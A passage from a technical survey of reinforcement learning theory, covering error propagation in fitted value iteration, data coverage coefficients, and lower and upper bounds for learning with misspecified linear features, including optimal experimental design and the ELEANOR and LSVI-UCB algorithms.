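| 1 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.30, 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.48, 1.46 | 1.47 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.59, 1.68 | 1.63 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Limit | 1.75, 2.00 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

In the limit, every fit undervalues gentle running by 0.125. Gentle running returns to the same state, so the shortfall accumulates to 0.125/(1 − 0.8) = 0.625, the maximum possible under the recursion.

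The general loss bound for action values, 2ε/(1−γ)², gives 6.25 here, which is more than the whole value range of 5. Because this iteration has converged to a single function, its fresh error equals that function's Bellman residual. The residual bound therefore applies and gives 2 × 0.125/0.2 = 1.25, much closer to the worst possible loss of 0.83.

If the iteration never settles, its last function is close to the backup of the function before it but may be far from its own backup. The extra factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because the learner follows one greedy policy forever, although the final function was fitted to a different continuation. The learner can avoid this factor by storing all K functions and acting greedily for the last one at the first step, the one before it at the second step, and so on. Each function then predicts, to within ε, the reward of the policy that actually follows, and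 the telescoping argument gives a bound of about 2ε/(1−γ) for large K. In the example with γ = 0.99, this reduces the bound from 198 to about 2.

Late errors matter most under either scheme. With γ = 0.9, an error made 50 rounds before the end has about half a percent of its original weight. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári prove in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* that the influence of early errors decays exponentially, and they recommend more samples or richer function classes in later rounds.

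### Where the data distribution enters

These bounds require a fit that is accurate in every state, but least squares minimizes the average squared error over the data. With a million equally weighted states, converting a root-mean-square error to a bound on the error in every state would multiply the bound by 1,000. Munos instead tracks which states each error can affect.

Let eₖ = T Vₖ − Vₖ₊₁ be the fresh error in round k, and let P^π g be the average of g at the next state under policy π. T contains a maximum, which makes it hard to follow an average through it. Munos replaces it with the optimal policy π* on one side and the greedy policy πₖ for Vₖ on the other:

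γP^πₖ(V* − Vₖ) + eₖ ≤ V* − Vₖ₊₁ ≤ γP^π*(V* − Vₖ) + eₖ.

The right-hand inequality holds because T Vₖ is at least the backup of Vₖ under π*. The left-hand inequality holds because V* = T V* is at least the backup of V* under πₖ. Repeated substitution replaces each old error with discounted averages of eₖ over the states that some sequence of policies reaches some number of steps later. An average never exceeds the maximum, so a pointwise analysis needs no condition on the data.

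If we know only the average error over a data distribution μ, we need coverage to bound the error under the distribution ν of states that the policies reach. With C again the largest ratio of ν to μ, the earlier factor of √C for root-mean-square errors becomes C^(1/p) for any p ≥ 1, because

(E_ν|eₖ|)^p ≤ E_ν|eₖ|^p ≤ C × E_μ|eₖ|^p.

The left-hand step is Jensen's inequality, and the right-hand step replaces each probability under ν with C times its probability under μ.

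Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, turn this into a guarantee for a learner with a generative model. For each number of steps m, let c(m) be the largest ratio between how often any sequence of m policies ends in a state and how often μ contains it. Their concentrability coefficient is

C = (1−γ)² × Σ m γ^(m−1) c(m), summed over m ≥ 1.

The weights (1−γ)² m γ^(m−1) add up to 1, so C is a weighted average of the ratios. The factor m arises because there are m ways to divide m steps between earlier rounds of fitting and later steps of the final policy. The average number of steps under these weights is (1+γ)/(1−γ), which is 19 for γ = 0.9 and 199 for γ = 0.99. Coverage a few steps ahead is therefore not enough. After many rounds and with enough samples, the loss, averaged in the p-norm over starting states, is at most about

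2γ/(1−γ)² × C^(1/p) × ε,

where ε is the inherent Bellman error in the p-norm under μ. With γ = 0.9, a root-mean-square ε of 0.01 and C = 25, the bound is 9 out of a possible 10. A pointwise error of 0.01 would give 1.8.

The condition takes a maximum over policy sequences because nobody knows in advance which greedy policies the fitting will produce. Chen and Jiang simplify it to a single constant that applies to every state-action distribution any policy can produce at any step. Evaluating one fixed policy only requires the data to cover what that policy visits. Some algorithms for logged data avoid multiplying ε by a coverage factor.

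Munos and Szepesvári also consider a stricter condition, under which no transition probability exceeds C times the probability of the next state under μ. This condition bounds the loss from every starting state, but C tends to be small only when transitions are noisy. If moves are deterministic and μ is uniform over N states, C equals N. In Munos's example of a walk along a chain, the one-step coefficient is N, but the coefficient that averages over future steps can be small and independent of N.

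The largest ratio can overstate the problem when it comes from states that matter little. Farahmand and colleagues replace it with the root mean square of the ratio over the data. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time in states that make up one millionth of the data, and matches the data closely elsewhere. The largest ratio is 10,000, so the factor √C is 100, but the root-mean-square ratio is about 10.

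Their own illustration is less favourable than it looks. A policy drifts to one end of a chain of 1,000 states, and the data are uniform. The largest ratio approaches 1,000, and the root-mean-square ratio approaches about 32. But when the older bound measures errors by their root mean square, it uses the square root of the largest ratio, which is also about 32.

### Why a small error for Q* is not enough

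All the bounds for fitted value iteration depend on the fresh error in each round, which can grow without limit even when the class contains the true value function. *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) proves this with the two-state process used earlier as an example of divergence. State 1 leads to state 2, where the process stays, and both states have zero reward.

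A weight w gives the states the values w and 2w, so both targets are 2γw. Least squares with equal weight on the two states chooses the w′ that minimizes

(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (w′ − 2γw) + 2(2w′ − 2γw) = 0, or 5w′ = 6γw. Each round therefore multiplies the weight by 6γ/5, so the weight diverges from any nonzero starting value when γ is above 5/6.

The backup reduces the largest value from 2|w| to 2γ|w|. The fit then raises it by a factor of 1.2, to 2.4γ|w|, because a linear fit has to overshoot the target in state 2 to come closer to the target in state 1. When γ exceeds 5/6, the fit increases the largest value by more than the backup reduces it.

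Minimizing the largest error instead of the squared error is worse, because it gives w′ = 4γw/3, which diverges for γ above 3/4. The remaining error, 2γ|w|/3, grows in proportion to the weight. Munos and Szepesvári observe that the inherent Bellman error is infinite in examples of this kind, and their bound correctly allows for divergence. Limiting the weight to |w| ≤ B makes the inherent error finite, but least squares then drives the weight to B or −B, where it stays, with an error of 2B in state 2.

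The data contain both states equally often, and no policy can visit either state more than twice as often as that, so poor coverage isn't the cause. The proportions still matter. If a fraction q of the data comes from state 2, each round multiplies the weight by 2γ(1+q)/(1+3q). For γ = 0.9, this factor is below 1 once q exceeds two thirds. A process that starts in state 1 spends 90% of its discounted time in state 2, and with data in that proportion the weight shrinks by about 8% a round.

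The learner has no reward to lose in the original example, but adding a starting state gives it one. In that state, the learner can quit for a reward of 1, which ends the process, or move on to state 1 and earn nothing. A separate feature for the starting state lets the class represent the optimal values exactly. The learner estimates the value of moving on as γw. With γ = 0.9 and a starting weight of 0.01, this estimate exceeds 1 after 62 rounds, and from then on the greedy policy moves on and gives up the only reward available. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that least-squares value iteration can also produce poor control policies in problems with several actions, even when the class contains the optimal value function.

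*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings as a practical weakness of reinforcement learning. But some restricted fitting methods do converge, including those whose fitting step Π never increases the largest difference between two sets of targets. Averaging the targets of nearby states has this property, as does assigning each group of states a weighted average of its members' targets. A backup followed by Π then multiplies the largest difference by at most γ, so the iteration converges to some V̂.

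For these methods, closeness to V* is enough. Let g be a function that Π leaves unchanged and that lies within ε of V*. Both V̂ = ΠT V̂ and g = Πg are outputs of Π, so they differ by at most ‖T V̂ − g‖∞, which is at most γ‖V̂ − V*‖∞ + ε. Adding the distance from g to V* gives

‖V̂ − V*‖∞ ≤ γ‖V̂ − V*‖∞ + 2ε, and therefore ‖V̂ − V*‖∞ ≤ 2ε/(1−γ).

By the greedy bound, the resulting loss of reward is at most 4γε/(1−γ)². This guarantee limits which approximation methods the learner can use, and it excludes ordinary least squares on arbitrary features.

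Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove bounds of this kind for grouped states, where 2ε is the largest spread of optimal values within a group. They also give an example that attains both the value bound and the loss bound, so the loss can scale with 1/(1−γ)² for this method. Van Roy finds in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* that the loss bounds improve when states within each group are weighted by how often the resulting policy visits them in the long run.

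Tsitsiklis and Van Roy applied their method to Tetris, grouping positions by the height of the wall and the number of holes in it. They used a discount factor of 0.9999, which makes 1/(1−γ)² equal to 100 million. They regard such bounds as a minimum requirement for a sound method and suggest that real applications may rarely approach the worst case.

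## Why error can grow with the number of features

The bounds in the previous section take the error of each fit as given. But a learner has to produce that fit from the actions it has tried, and the fit may be far less accurate on others. With d features, the error can be about √d times ε, where ε is the distance from the target to the nearest linear function.

Error can grow with the number of features even in a one-step problem, or bandit, with noiseless rewards. Suppose a learner must choose one of A actions. Action a has a fixed reward r(a), and the learner knows a vector φ(a) of d features for each action. Some unknown weight vector θ satisfies |r(a) − φ(a)·θ| ≤ ε for every action. Each query reveals the exact reward of one action. After its queries, the learner must name an action whose reward is less than η below the best. If A is too large for the learner to try every action, it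 must rely mainly on the features to find a good one.

### One rewarding action among many

Du and colleagues found the obstacle in sequential problems, and Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) reduced it to the one-step form in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*. Their proof uses a problem in which only one action is rewarding, and the features look informative but don't reveal which action it is.

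1. Let one action pay η and all others pay nothing. Every query returns zero until the learner hits the paying action, so the answers never tell it where to look next. If the paying action is equally likely to be anywhere in the learner's search order, the search takes about A/2 queries on average.
2. No more than d unit vectors in d dimensions can be exactly perpendicular, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. Draw A unit vectors at random. The inner product of any two exceeds τ in size with probability at most e^(−dτ²/4), provided dτ² is at least 6. For A = e^(dτ²/8) this probability is 1/A², and there are fewer than A²/2 pairs. With probability at least one half, therefore, no pair exceeds τ.
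3. Use these vectors as features, with τ = ε/η, and let θ be η times the feature vector of the paying action. The linear prediction is η for that action and at most ητ = ε in size for every other, so it is within ε of every reward. The same features work whichever action pays, so they don't help the search.

Solving for the number of actions gives

queries ≥ ½ exp( (d−1)/8 × (ε/η)² ).

With d = 801 and a tolerance of η = 2ε, the exponent is 25 and the learner can need about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ queries. The bound falls to about 33,000 queries at η = 3ε and 260 at η = 4ε. It counts queries rather than computing time, so a faster computer would not lower it.

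This is consistent with the agnostic guarantee for supervised learning, which concerns average error. When all actions are equally likely in the hidden-action problem, predicting zero everywhere has a mean squared error of η²/A, but its one large error is at the best action.

### Measuring the right actions

A learner that accepts a larger loss needs far fewer queries, but it has to choose them well. Suppose there are two features, and the learner queries actions with features (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). It can recover the second weight only by dividing the difference between the two rewards by 0.01. If each reward deviates by up to ε, its estimate of that weight can be off by 200ε, and so can its prediction for an action with features (0, 1). If the learner queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the error in each weight is at most ε.

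Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, extends this idea to any set of features. A design ρ gives each action a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Let

G = Σ ρ(a) φ(a) φ(a)ᵀ and g(ρ) = max over b of φ(b)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(b).

When g is large, small errors in the measured rewards can cause a large error in the prediction for some action b. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the best design attains g = d whenever the feature vectors span all d dimensions. Some design with g ≤ 2d uses at most 4d log log d + 16 actions.

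The learner queries those actions once each and computes the weighted least-squares estimate θ̂ = G⁻¹ Σ ρ(a) r(a) φ(a). Write each reward as r(a) = φ(a)·θ + e(a), where e(a) is at most ε in size. Substituting this into the estimate gives θ̂ − θ = G⁻¹ Σ ρ(a) e(a) φ(a). For any action b, queried or not,

|φ(b)·(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ ε Σ ρ(a) |φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(a)|
≤ ε √( Σ ρ(a) (φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(a))² )
= ε √( φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(b) ) ≤ ε√(2d).

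The second line holds because an average never exceeds the root mean square, and the third because the sum under the root equals φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹GG⁻¹φ(b). The reward of b can itself deviate from the linear function by ε, so every prediction is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the true reward. Choosing the action with the highest prediction costs at most twice that:

loss ≤ 2ε(1 + √(2d)).

For d = 801, the right-hand side is just above 82ε, and the design needs about 6,100 queries, however many actions there are. Relaxing the tolerance from 2ε to about 82ε cuts the worst-case number of queries by a factor of about six million.

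The two bounds are still far apart at this size. With 6,100 queries, the lower bound only rules out a guarantee better than about 3.3ε. The gap widens slowly as d grows: for any number of queries polynomial in d, the unavoidable loss is of order ε√(d/log d), while the design's loss is of order ε√d. When rewards are noisy and losses during learning count, the learner's regret per round also includes a term of order ε√d.

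### How the features determine the factor

The factor of √d is a worst case over feature sets. For a particular set Φ and a budget of q queries, Lattimore and colleagues define

λ_q(Φ) = min over sets M of q actions, max over v ≠ 0, of ( max over all a of |φ(a)·v| ) / ( max over a in M of |φ(a)·v| ).

Here v is a change in the weights. If v barely changes the predictions on the measured set M, deviations of size ε can keep the learner from detecting it, even if it greatly changes the prediction for some other action. λ_q is the largest ratio of the change for another action to the change on M when the learner has chosen M as well as possible.

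Suppose the learner measures the best M and takes any θ̂ that fits those q rewards to within ε. The predictions of θ̂ and θ then differ by at most 2ε on M, and so by at most 2ελ_q everywhere. Each reward deviates from θ's prediction by at most ε, so every estimate the learner makes is within ε(1 + 2λ_q) of the corresponding reward.

No method can do much better at estimating every reward. Let λ_q be above 1, and suppose all q queries return zero. Scale the weights v so that their predictions on the measured actions are at most ε in size, which the deviations can cancel exactly. Some other action then has a linear prediction of at least ελ_q, and its own deviation can add another ε. The weights −v fit the data equally well, so that action's reward may be ε(1 + λ_q) or −ε(1 + λ_q), and any estimate is off by at least ε(1 + λ_q) in one of these cases. Finding one good action may be easier, and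 Lattimore and colleagues give no matching lower bound for it.

The optimal design implies that λ_q is at most √(2d) once q reaches 4d log log d + 16, but for some features it is much smaller. If every feature vector is a weighted average of q measured ones, no prediction can change by more than the largest change on the measured actions, so λ_q = 1 and the estimates are within 3ε for any d. Features that only record which of d groups an action belongs to, as in state aggregation, also have λ_q = 1 when q = d.

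The factor reaches √d when many actions combine all the features. Suppose the learner measures d actions, each with a feature vector that has a 1 in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Another action's feature vector has 1/√d in every coordinate. If all d measured rewards are too high by ε, the prediction for this action is too high by d × ε/√d = ε√d. The learner could measure that action too, but 2^d vectors have entries of 1/√d or −1/√d, and each combines the errors with a different pattern of signs.

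Designers rarely choose features as random directions, so the hidden-action example may be unlike a typical application. But a small d or a small ε doesn't by itself show that a particular set of features is safe. Whether they are safe depends on how far the learner has to extrapolate from what it can measure.

### From one decision to many

Du and colleagues replace the hidden action with a hidden path. Their process is a binary tree with H levels. The learner moves left or right at each state, and only one of the 2^(H−1) states at the bottom gives a reward of 1. They assign each state one of the nearly perpendicular vectors. The feature vector for each move has two halves, and the state's vector goes in one half for a left move and the other for a right move.

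Under any policy, the only state-action pair on each level that can have a positive value is the one on the path to the reward. Multiplying that pair's features by its value gives weights whose predictions are within ε of Q^π at every pair on the level. Q^π is therefore nearly realizable for every policy π, not only the optimal one.

The tree needs about 2^H nearly perpendicular vectors, which requires about 11H/ε² features. Equivalently, with d features, the construction works once ε is above roughly 3.3√(H/d). A learner that finds a policy within ½ of the optimum with probability 0.9 then needs on the order of 2^H trajectories. With H = 50 and ε = 0.1, the construction takes about 55,000 features, and the learner needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ trajectories. With a million features, an ε of 0.024 is enough. Networks with very wide final layers therefore need a smaller ε to stay below this threshold.

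The same features approximate every individual transition probability to within ε, so an approximate model of this kind doesn't help either. This approximation is weak because small errors spread over millions of next states can add up to a large total variation distance. Du and colleagues note that algorithms with polynomial sample complexity exist when the total variation error is small.

Lattimore and colleagues use the optimal design to obtain a positive result for discounted problems when every Q^π is within ε of linear and the learner has a generative model. They compute a near-optimal design over the feature vectors of all state-action pairs, which selects at most 4d log log d + 16 pairs, and then run approximate policy iteration. In each round, the learner simulates the current policy many times from each selected pair, averages the discounted returns, and fits a linear function to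 these averages by weighted least squares.

The simulations measure Q^π directly, so the new targets don't depend on the previous fit. If they did, each round could multiply the error from the previous round by another √d.

The number and length of the simulations keep each average within 2ε of the true value. Adding this measurement error to the misspecification in the design argument gives a fit within ε(1 + 3√(2d)) of Q^π at every pair. Repeated policy improvement multiplies the error by a constant over 1−γ, and the greedy bound from the previous section contributes another 2/(1−γ). The final policy satisfies

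loss ≤ constant × ε√d/(1−γ)²,

after about d/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) simulated steps, up to logarithmic factors. Neither quantity depends on the number of states, although computing the design requires a pass through all the feature vectors.

The constant in the guarantee is large. For d = 801 and γ = 0.9, the steps of the proof give a bound of about 78,000ε. No policy can lose more than 10, so the guarantee is informative only when ε is below about 0.00013. Lattimore and colleagues believe that the factor of 1/(1−γ)² can't be improved.

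### When only a few features matter

Sparsity can remove the factor of √d, but the learner needs more queries. A weight vector θ is k-sparse if only k of its d entries are nonzero. The learner knows k but not which entries are nonzero. Dong and Yang (2023) show in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* that in the one-step problem, such a learner can find an action whose value is within a constant multiple of ε of the best. It needs on the order of (1/ε)^k × (d choose k) queries, where (d choose k) is the number of ways to pick k features out of d. The result assumes that θ and all feature vectors have length at most 1.

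The algorithm lists every candidate made up of k features and weights from a fine grid. While two candidates disagree by more than a few ε about some action, the learner queries that action and deletes a candidate that predicted it badly. The candidate nearest to θ always predicts well enough to stay on the list. Each query deletes at least one candidate, so the number of queries can't exceed the length of the list. When no large disagreement remains, every candidate left is within a few ε of the one nearest to θ on all actions.

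With d = 801, k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the list has about 540 million entries, which means many queries. But the general guarantee of 82ε would be useless here, because it equals 8.2 and all rewards lie between −1.1 and 1.1.

A variant replaces the grid with an optimal design for each choice of k features. This removes the factor (1/ε)^k from the number of queries but raises the error to order ε√k. Dong and Yang also adapt the hidden-action argument to sparse vectors. They show that if the tolerance η is not too large, a learner can need about exp(c × kε/η) queries for some constant c. When η is a fixed multiple of ε, this lower bound is exponential in k, though it doesn't contain the factor (d choose k).

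*Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2025) extends the result to online learning over H steps. It assumes only that at each step Q* is within ε of a k-sparse linear function. Its algorithm returns a policy whose loss is at most 2Hε plus terms that shrink with finer grids and more data. The number of samples grows as d^k × H³, which is polynomial in d if k is fixed.

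Solving one bandit per step, from the last step back to the first, would not give this result. Suppose there is one feature, equal to ε for every action, and its weight is either 1 or −1. Even if every action queried so far has reward zero, an action not yet queried may have reward 2ε or −2ε. A learner must therefore query nearly all the actions to guarantee an error below 2ε on every estimate. If the error doubled like this at each step, it would grow by a factor of 2^H over the episode.

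Du, Yang and Wang avoid the doubling by not requiring accurate estimates everywhere. Their learner keeps a separate list of candidate weights for each step. In each round, it works forward from the first step, choosing the candidate with the highest average predicted value over the states that its earlier choices lead to. It then follows the resulting greedy policy and compares each step's average prediction with the average of the reward plus the next step's prediction. If the first average exceeds the second by more than about 2ε, the learner deletes that step's candidate.

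Apart from grid and sampling error, this test never deletes the candidate nearest to Q*. That candidate's predictions are at most ε too high. The candidate chosen for the next step predicts an average value at most ε below the optimum, because the candidate nearest to Q* for that step was also available. Together, the two errors are at most 2ε. Once a round passes without a deletion, the telescoping sum from the previous section bounds the policy's loss by 2Hε.

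The factor of H can't be removed. Du, Yang and Wang prove that, for any T up to H/2, getting the loss below Hε/(2T) can take at least 0.1 × T × 2^T samples, even with a single feature. They divide a binary tree into blocks of T levels, and in each block only one sequence of T moves earns a reward, of size ε. The same function is within ε of Q* whichever sequences earn the rewards, so the learner has to find them by trial. With H = 100 and T = 50, getting the loss below ε can take 5.6 × 10¹⁵ samples.

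### Exactly linear Q* can also be hard

In the one-step problem, the difficulty disappears when ε = 0, because querying d actions with linearly independent features determines θ and therefore every reward. Exact linearity is also enough in sequential problems with deterministic transitions and rewards. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2013 that a learner can then act suboptimally at most d times over any number of episodes.

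*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that when rewards are random, a learner can need a number of queries exponential in either d or H, even if Q* is exactly linear and the learner has a generative model. In the paper's MDP, one of exponentially many actions is optimal throughout the tree. Its advantage is at least ¼ at the first step but exponentially small at the last, where the noise in the rewards hides it. The learner can either search all the actions for the optimal one or take an enormous number of samples at the last step.

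Transitions in this example are deterministic, and only the last rewards are random. Policy iteration with an optimal design needs every Q^π to be linear, so its guarantee doesn't contradict the result. Weisz and colleagues also show that least-squares value iteration finds a policy within η of the optimum using about H⁵d^(H+1)/η² queries. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of states, but the method is practical only for very short episodes.

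One remedy for the tiny advantage at the last step is to assume that the best action beats every other by a fixed gap in every state. This works with a generative model. The learner can estimate Q* at the last step accurately enough to identify the best actions, then simulate those actions to measure Q* one step earlier. Estimation errors don't accumulate because the learner follows optimal actions from there on.

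For an online learner the gap isn't enough, as Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, prove. They take unit vectors v(1), v(2), ... whose inner products with one another are at most 1/6 in size. About e^(d/288) of these fit in d dimensions. Each vector has its own state and its own action, and one action a* is secretly the best. For different i and j, let

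p(i, j) = v(i)·v(j) + 1/3,

which lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Before the last step, the process works as follows in any state i other than a*:

- Action a* earns p(i, a*) and ends the episode.
- Action i earns 1/8 and ends the episode.
- Any other action j earns −p(i, j)/3. It leads to state j with probability p(i, j), and otherwise ends the episode.

In state j the best choice is a*, with value v(j)·v(a*) + 1/3. The value of taking action j in state i is therefore

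Q*(i, j) = −p(i, j)/3 + p(i, j) × [ v(j)·v(a*) + 1/3 ] = p(i, j) × v(j)·v(a*).

This is exactly linear, with weights v(a*) and features p(i, j)v(j) that don't depend on a*. One extra feature handles the action that earns 1/8. The overlaps between feature vectors, which were errors of size ε in the one-step problem, are real differences in value here because the transition probabilities and rewards compensate for them.

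Before the last step, the rewards of the wrong actions give no information about a*. To learn about a*, the learner must either choose it from exponentially many actions or survive to the last step, and it survives each step with probability at most ½. Small gaps don't cause this difficulty, since the best action's value exceeds that of any other action by at least 1/24 in every state. A generative model would let the learner go straight to the last step, so under these assumptions online learning can be exponentially harder than learning with a generative model.

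Both constructions use exponentially many actions, but a small action set doesn't remove the problem in general. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz and Szepesvári, 2021) proves an exponential lower bound with a generative model when the number of actions grows only like the smaller of d^(1/4) and √H. If the number of actions is fixed and V* is linear, the TensorPlan planner needs only polynomially many queries. The paper extends this guarantee to linear Q* when transitions are deterministic, even if rewards are random.

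## Exploring online with an approximate class

An online learner can't query the state-action pairs of an optimal design at will, and it has to collect reward while it learns. Most online algorithms with guarantees rely on optimism. The learner keeps a confidence set of value functions that are plausible given its data, and acts on the one that predicts the most reward. It loses little if the prediction is accurate, and if the prediction is wrong, the learner has tried something it had little data on, so the new observation shrinks the set.

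This argument works only if the confidence set contains a good approximation of the true value function. When the class is only approximately right, an ordinary confidence set eventually shrinks so far that it excludes every good approximation.

### Widening the confidence set

In a contextual bandit, each round offers a set of actions, which may change from round to round, and the learner picks one. As before, the average reward of an action with features φ is within ε of φ·θ for some unknown θ. After k rounds, least squares gives an estimate θ̂. Without noise, its predictions for the k past actions are the projection of the observed rewards onto the linear functions. The k deviations from linearity form a vector of length at most √k × ε, and projection never lengthens a vector, so

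√( Σᵢ (φᵢ·(θ̂ − θ))² ) ≤ √k × ε.

Noise adds about √d to the right-hand side, up to logarithmic factors. An ordinary confidence set allows only for the noise, so it can exclude θ once k exceeds roughly d/ε². To keep θ in the set, the learner needs a radius of about

ρₖ = √d + √k × ε.

The most favourable weights in the set give action a the value φ(a)·θ̂ + ρₖ wₖ(a). Here wₖ(a) = √(φ(a)ᵀGₖ⁻¹φ(a)), and Gₖ is the sum of φᵢφᵢᵀ over past rounds plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The width wₖ(a) is large when past actions provide little information about a.

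For example, let θ = (0.5, 0.6) and ε = 0.01. Each of the first two million rounds offers a single action, with features (1, 0) in half the rounds and (1, 0.1) in the other half. Their average rewards are 0.51 and 0.55, which are 0.01 above and 0.01 below their linear predictions. Least squares then estimates θ as (0.51, 0.4). After that, every round offers a choice between (1, 0) and a new action with features (0, 1), which gives a reward of 0.6.

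With a noise radius of 5, the ordinary set gives the new action a value of at most 0.47 and the old one about 0.52, so the learner keeps choosing the old action and loses 0.09 (9ε) per round. The extra radius of √k × ε raises the new action's optimistic value by 0.2, which equals the error in its estimate, and the learner then tries it. After 5,000 tries, the estimate has risen from 0.4 to 0.5, and it continues towards 0.6.

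The loss in a round is at most about twice ρₖ wₖ(a) for the chosen action. Choosing an action with a large width reduces later widths in the same direction, so the squared widths over K rounds add up to only about d, and the widths themselves to about √(dK). Multiplying by the radius gives a regret of order

d√K + √d × ε × K.

This algorithm is LinUCB, a standard method for linear bandits, with a larger radius. Zanette and colleagues note that Lattimore and colleagues independently proposed the same change and proved that LinUCB can fail without it.

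### ELEANOR

With several steps, the regression targets depend on the learner's own optimistic values for the next step. Adding the bonus ρₖ wₖ(a) to the estimate at every state, as LinUCB does, makes those values nonlinear in the features. A small inherent Bellman error guarantees that backups of linear functions are nearly linear, but the guarantee doesn't cover backups of a linear function plus a bonus. The resulting errors can grow exponentially with the horizon.

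ELEANOR, the algorithm of Zanette and colleagues, avoids this by changing the weights instead of the values at individual states. Let I be the inherent Bellman error, in the largest pointwise norm, and scale the rewards so that no policy's value exceeds 1 in size. Before episode k, ELEANOR chooses weights θ̄ₜ for all steps t = 1, ..., H at once:

- It maximizes the largest value of φ₁(s₁, a)·θ̄₁ over actions a, where s₁ is the episode's starting state.
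- At each step, θ̂ₜ must be the least-squares fit to the observed rewards plus the next-step values under θ̄ₜ₊₁.
- θ̄ₜ must equal θ̂ₜ + ξₜ, where the perturbation ξₜ satisfies √(ξₜᵀGₜₖξₜ) ≤ ρₜₖ. The radius ρₜₖ is of order √dₜ + √k × I, and Gₜₖ is the matrix Gₖ for step t.
- Every value φₜ(s, a)·θ̄ₜ must lie between −1 and 1.

The learner then follows the greedy policy for the chosen weights. A per-state bonus amounts to picking a separate best perturbation for every state. ELEANOR instead picks one perturbation per step, which keeps its value functions linear but means it can be optimistic only about the starting state. For example, if a feature is +1 in one later state and −1 in another, raising its weight raises the first state's value and lowers the second's.

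Optimism at the start is enough. Working backwards from the last step, define reference weights by taking the best linear approximation to each backup. Each approximation adds an error of at most I, so the reference value of the starting state is within H × I of V*. The allowed perturbations are large enough to cancel the noise and bias in each fit, so the reference weights satisfy all the constraints. The maximum is therefore at least V*(s₁) − H × I. The telescoping sum used earlier for Bellman residuals then bounds the gap between this promised value and what the policy earns by the widths along its path. With high probability,

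Regret(K) ≤ Σₜ dₜ√K + Σₜ √dₜ × I × K,

up to constants and logarithmic factors.

Average regret therefore has a floor of about Σₜ √dₜ × I. With 10 steps, 100 features per step and I = 0.001, the floor is 0.1, a tenth of the largest possible value. The statistical term falls to this level after d/I², or 100 million, episodes, and more data then brings little improvement.

The factor √d is the same as for a learner that can query an optimal design, which is surprising because an online learner's data may be very uneven. Its predictions for unfamiliar features can be far off, but an optimistic learner tries those features and corrects its predictions. Large errors are therefore temporary, and averaging over episodes recovers the factor √d.

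Zanette and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, up to constants and logarithms, once K is at least of order (Σₜ dₜ)². They place a hard misspecified bandit at every step, which gives a lower bound that matches both terms of the upper bound. The upper bound is consistent with the exponential lower bounds for larger errors because it guarantees nothing when I is above about 1/√d, where it allows a loss of order 1 in every episode.

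The loss is linear in I only because the learner can collect its own data. For learning from a fixed dataset, Golowich and Moitra prove that the loss scales with √I and that no algorithm can improve this scaling.

### The missing efficient algorithm

ELEANOR needs few episodes, but nobody knows how to solve its optimization problem efficiently. The problem is nonconvex because the fit at each step depends on a maximum over actions at the next step. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) describes the general question of computational efficiency as open even when I = 0.

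Efficient algorithms exist for restricted cases, such as problems with few actions. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gives an algorithm that explores using bonuses whose Bellman backups remain linear. Its sample complexity and running time are polynomial for any fixed number of actions A, but the exponent grows in proportion to A.

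*Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, 2024) allows any number of actions but assumes that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. The learner doesn't know these transitions in advance, and rewards and starting states may be random. The learner adds random noise to its weights only in feature directions that its data don't cover. With deterministic transitions and exact completeness, the fitted next-step values are exact within the covered directions. Each episode that leaves the covered directions adds a new one at some step, which can happen at most d times per step. The learner can therefore add very large noise without often losing reward because of it.

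A positive inherent Bellman error weakens this argument, because the fits are no longer exact. The regret bound then contains the terms

√I × d^1.5 × H^1.5 × K and I × κ × d^1.5 × H × K,

where κ becomes large if some set of features is nearly linearly dependent. In these units each reward is at most 1. With d = 100, H = 10 and I = 0.0001, the first term alone is about 316 per episode, although no policy can lose more than 10. ELEANOR's corresponding term, in the same units, is 0.01. Wu and colleagues also assume a subroutine that finds the best feature vector over all states and actions. Mhammedi and colleagues need only the best action in a given state, but they assume exact completeness.

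### Bonuses and general function classes

A per-state bonus is safe if the class can approximate the backup of every bounded function, including nonlinear ones. A linear MDP satisfies this condition exactly. Chi Jin and colleagues used this condition in 2020 for LSVI-UCB, which runs one least-squares regression per step and adds the LinUCB bonus to each estimate. For an approximately linear MDP, they require the true transition probabilities to be within ζ of a linear model at every state-action pair. This is a much stronger requirement than a small inherent Bellman error.

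LSVI-UCB is easy to compute, but its guarantee is weaker by a factor of √d. Zanette and colleagues attribute the loss in the statistical term to the bonus, which makes the set of possible regression targets more complex than the set of linear functions, so the confidence radius must cover noise for all of those targets. They remove another factor of √d from the misspecification term with a tighter projection argument.

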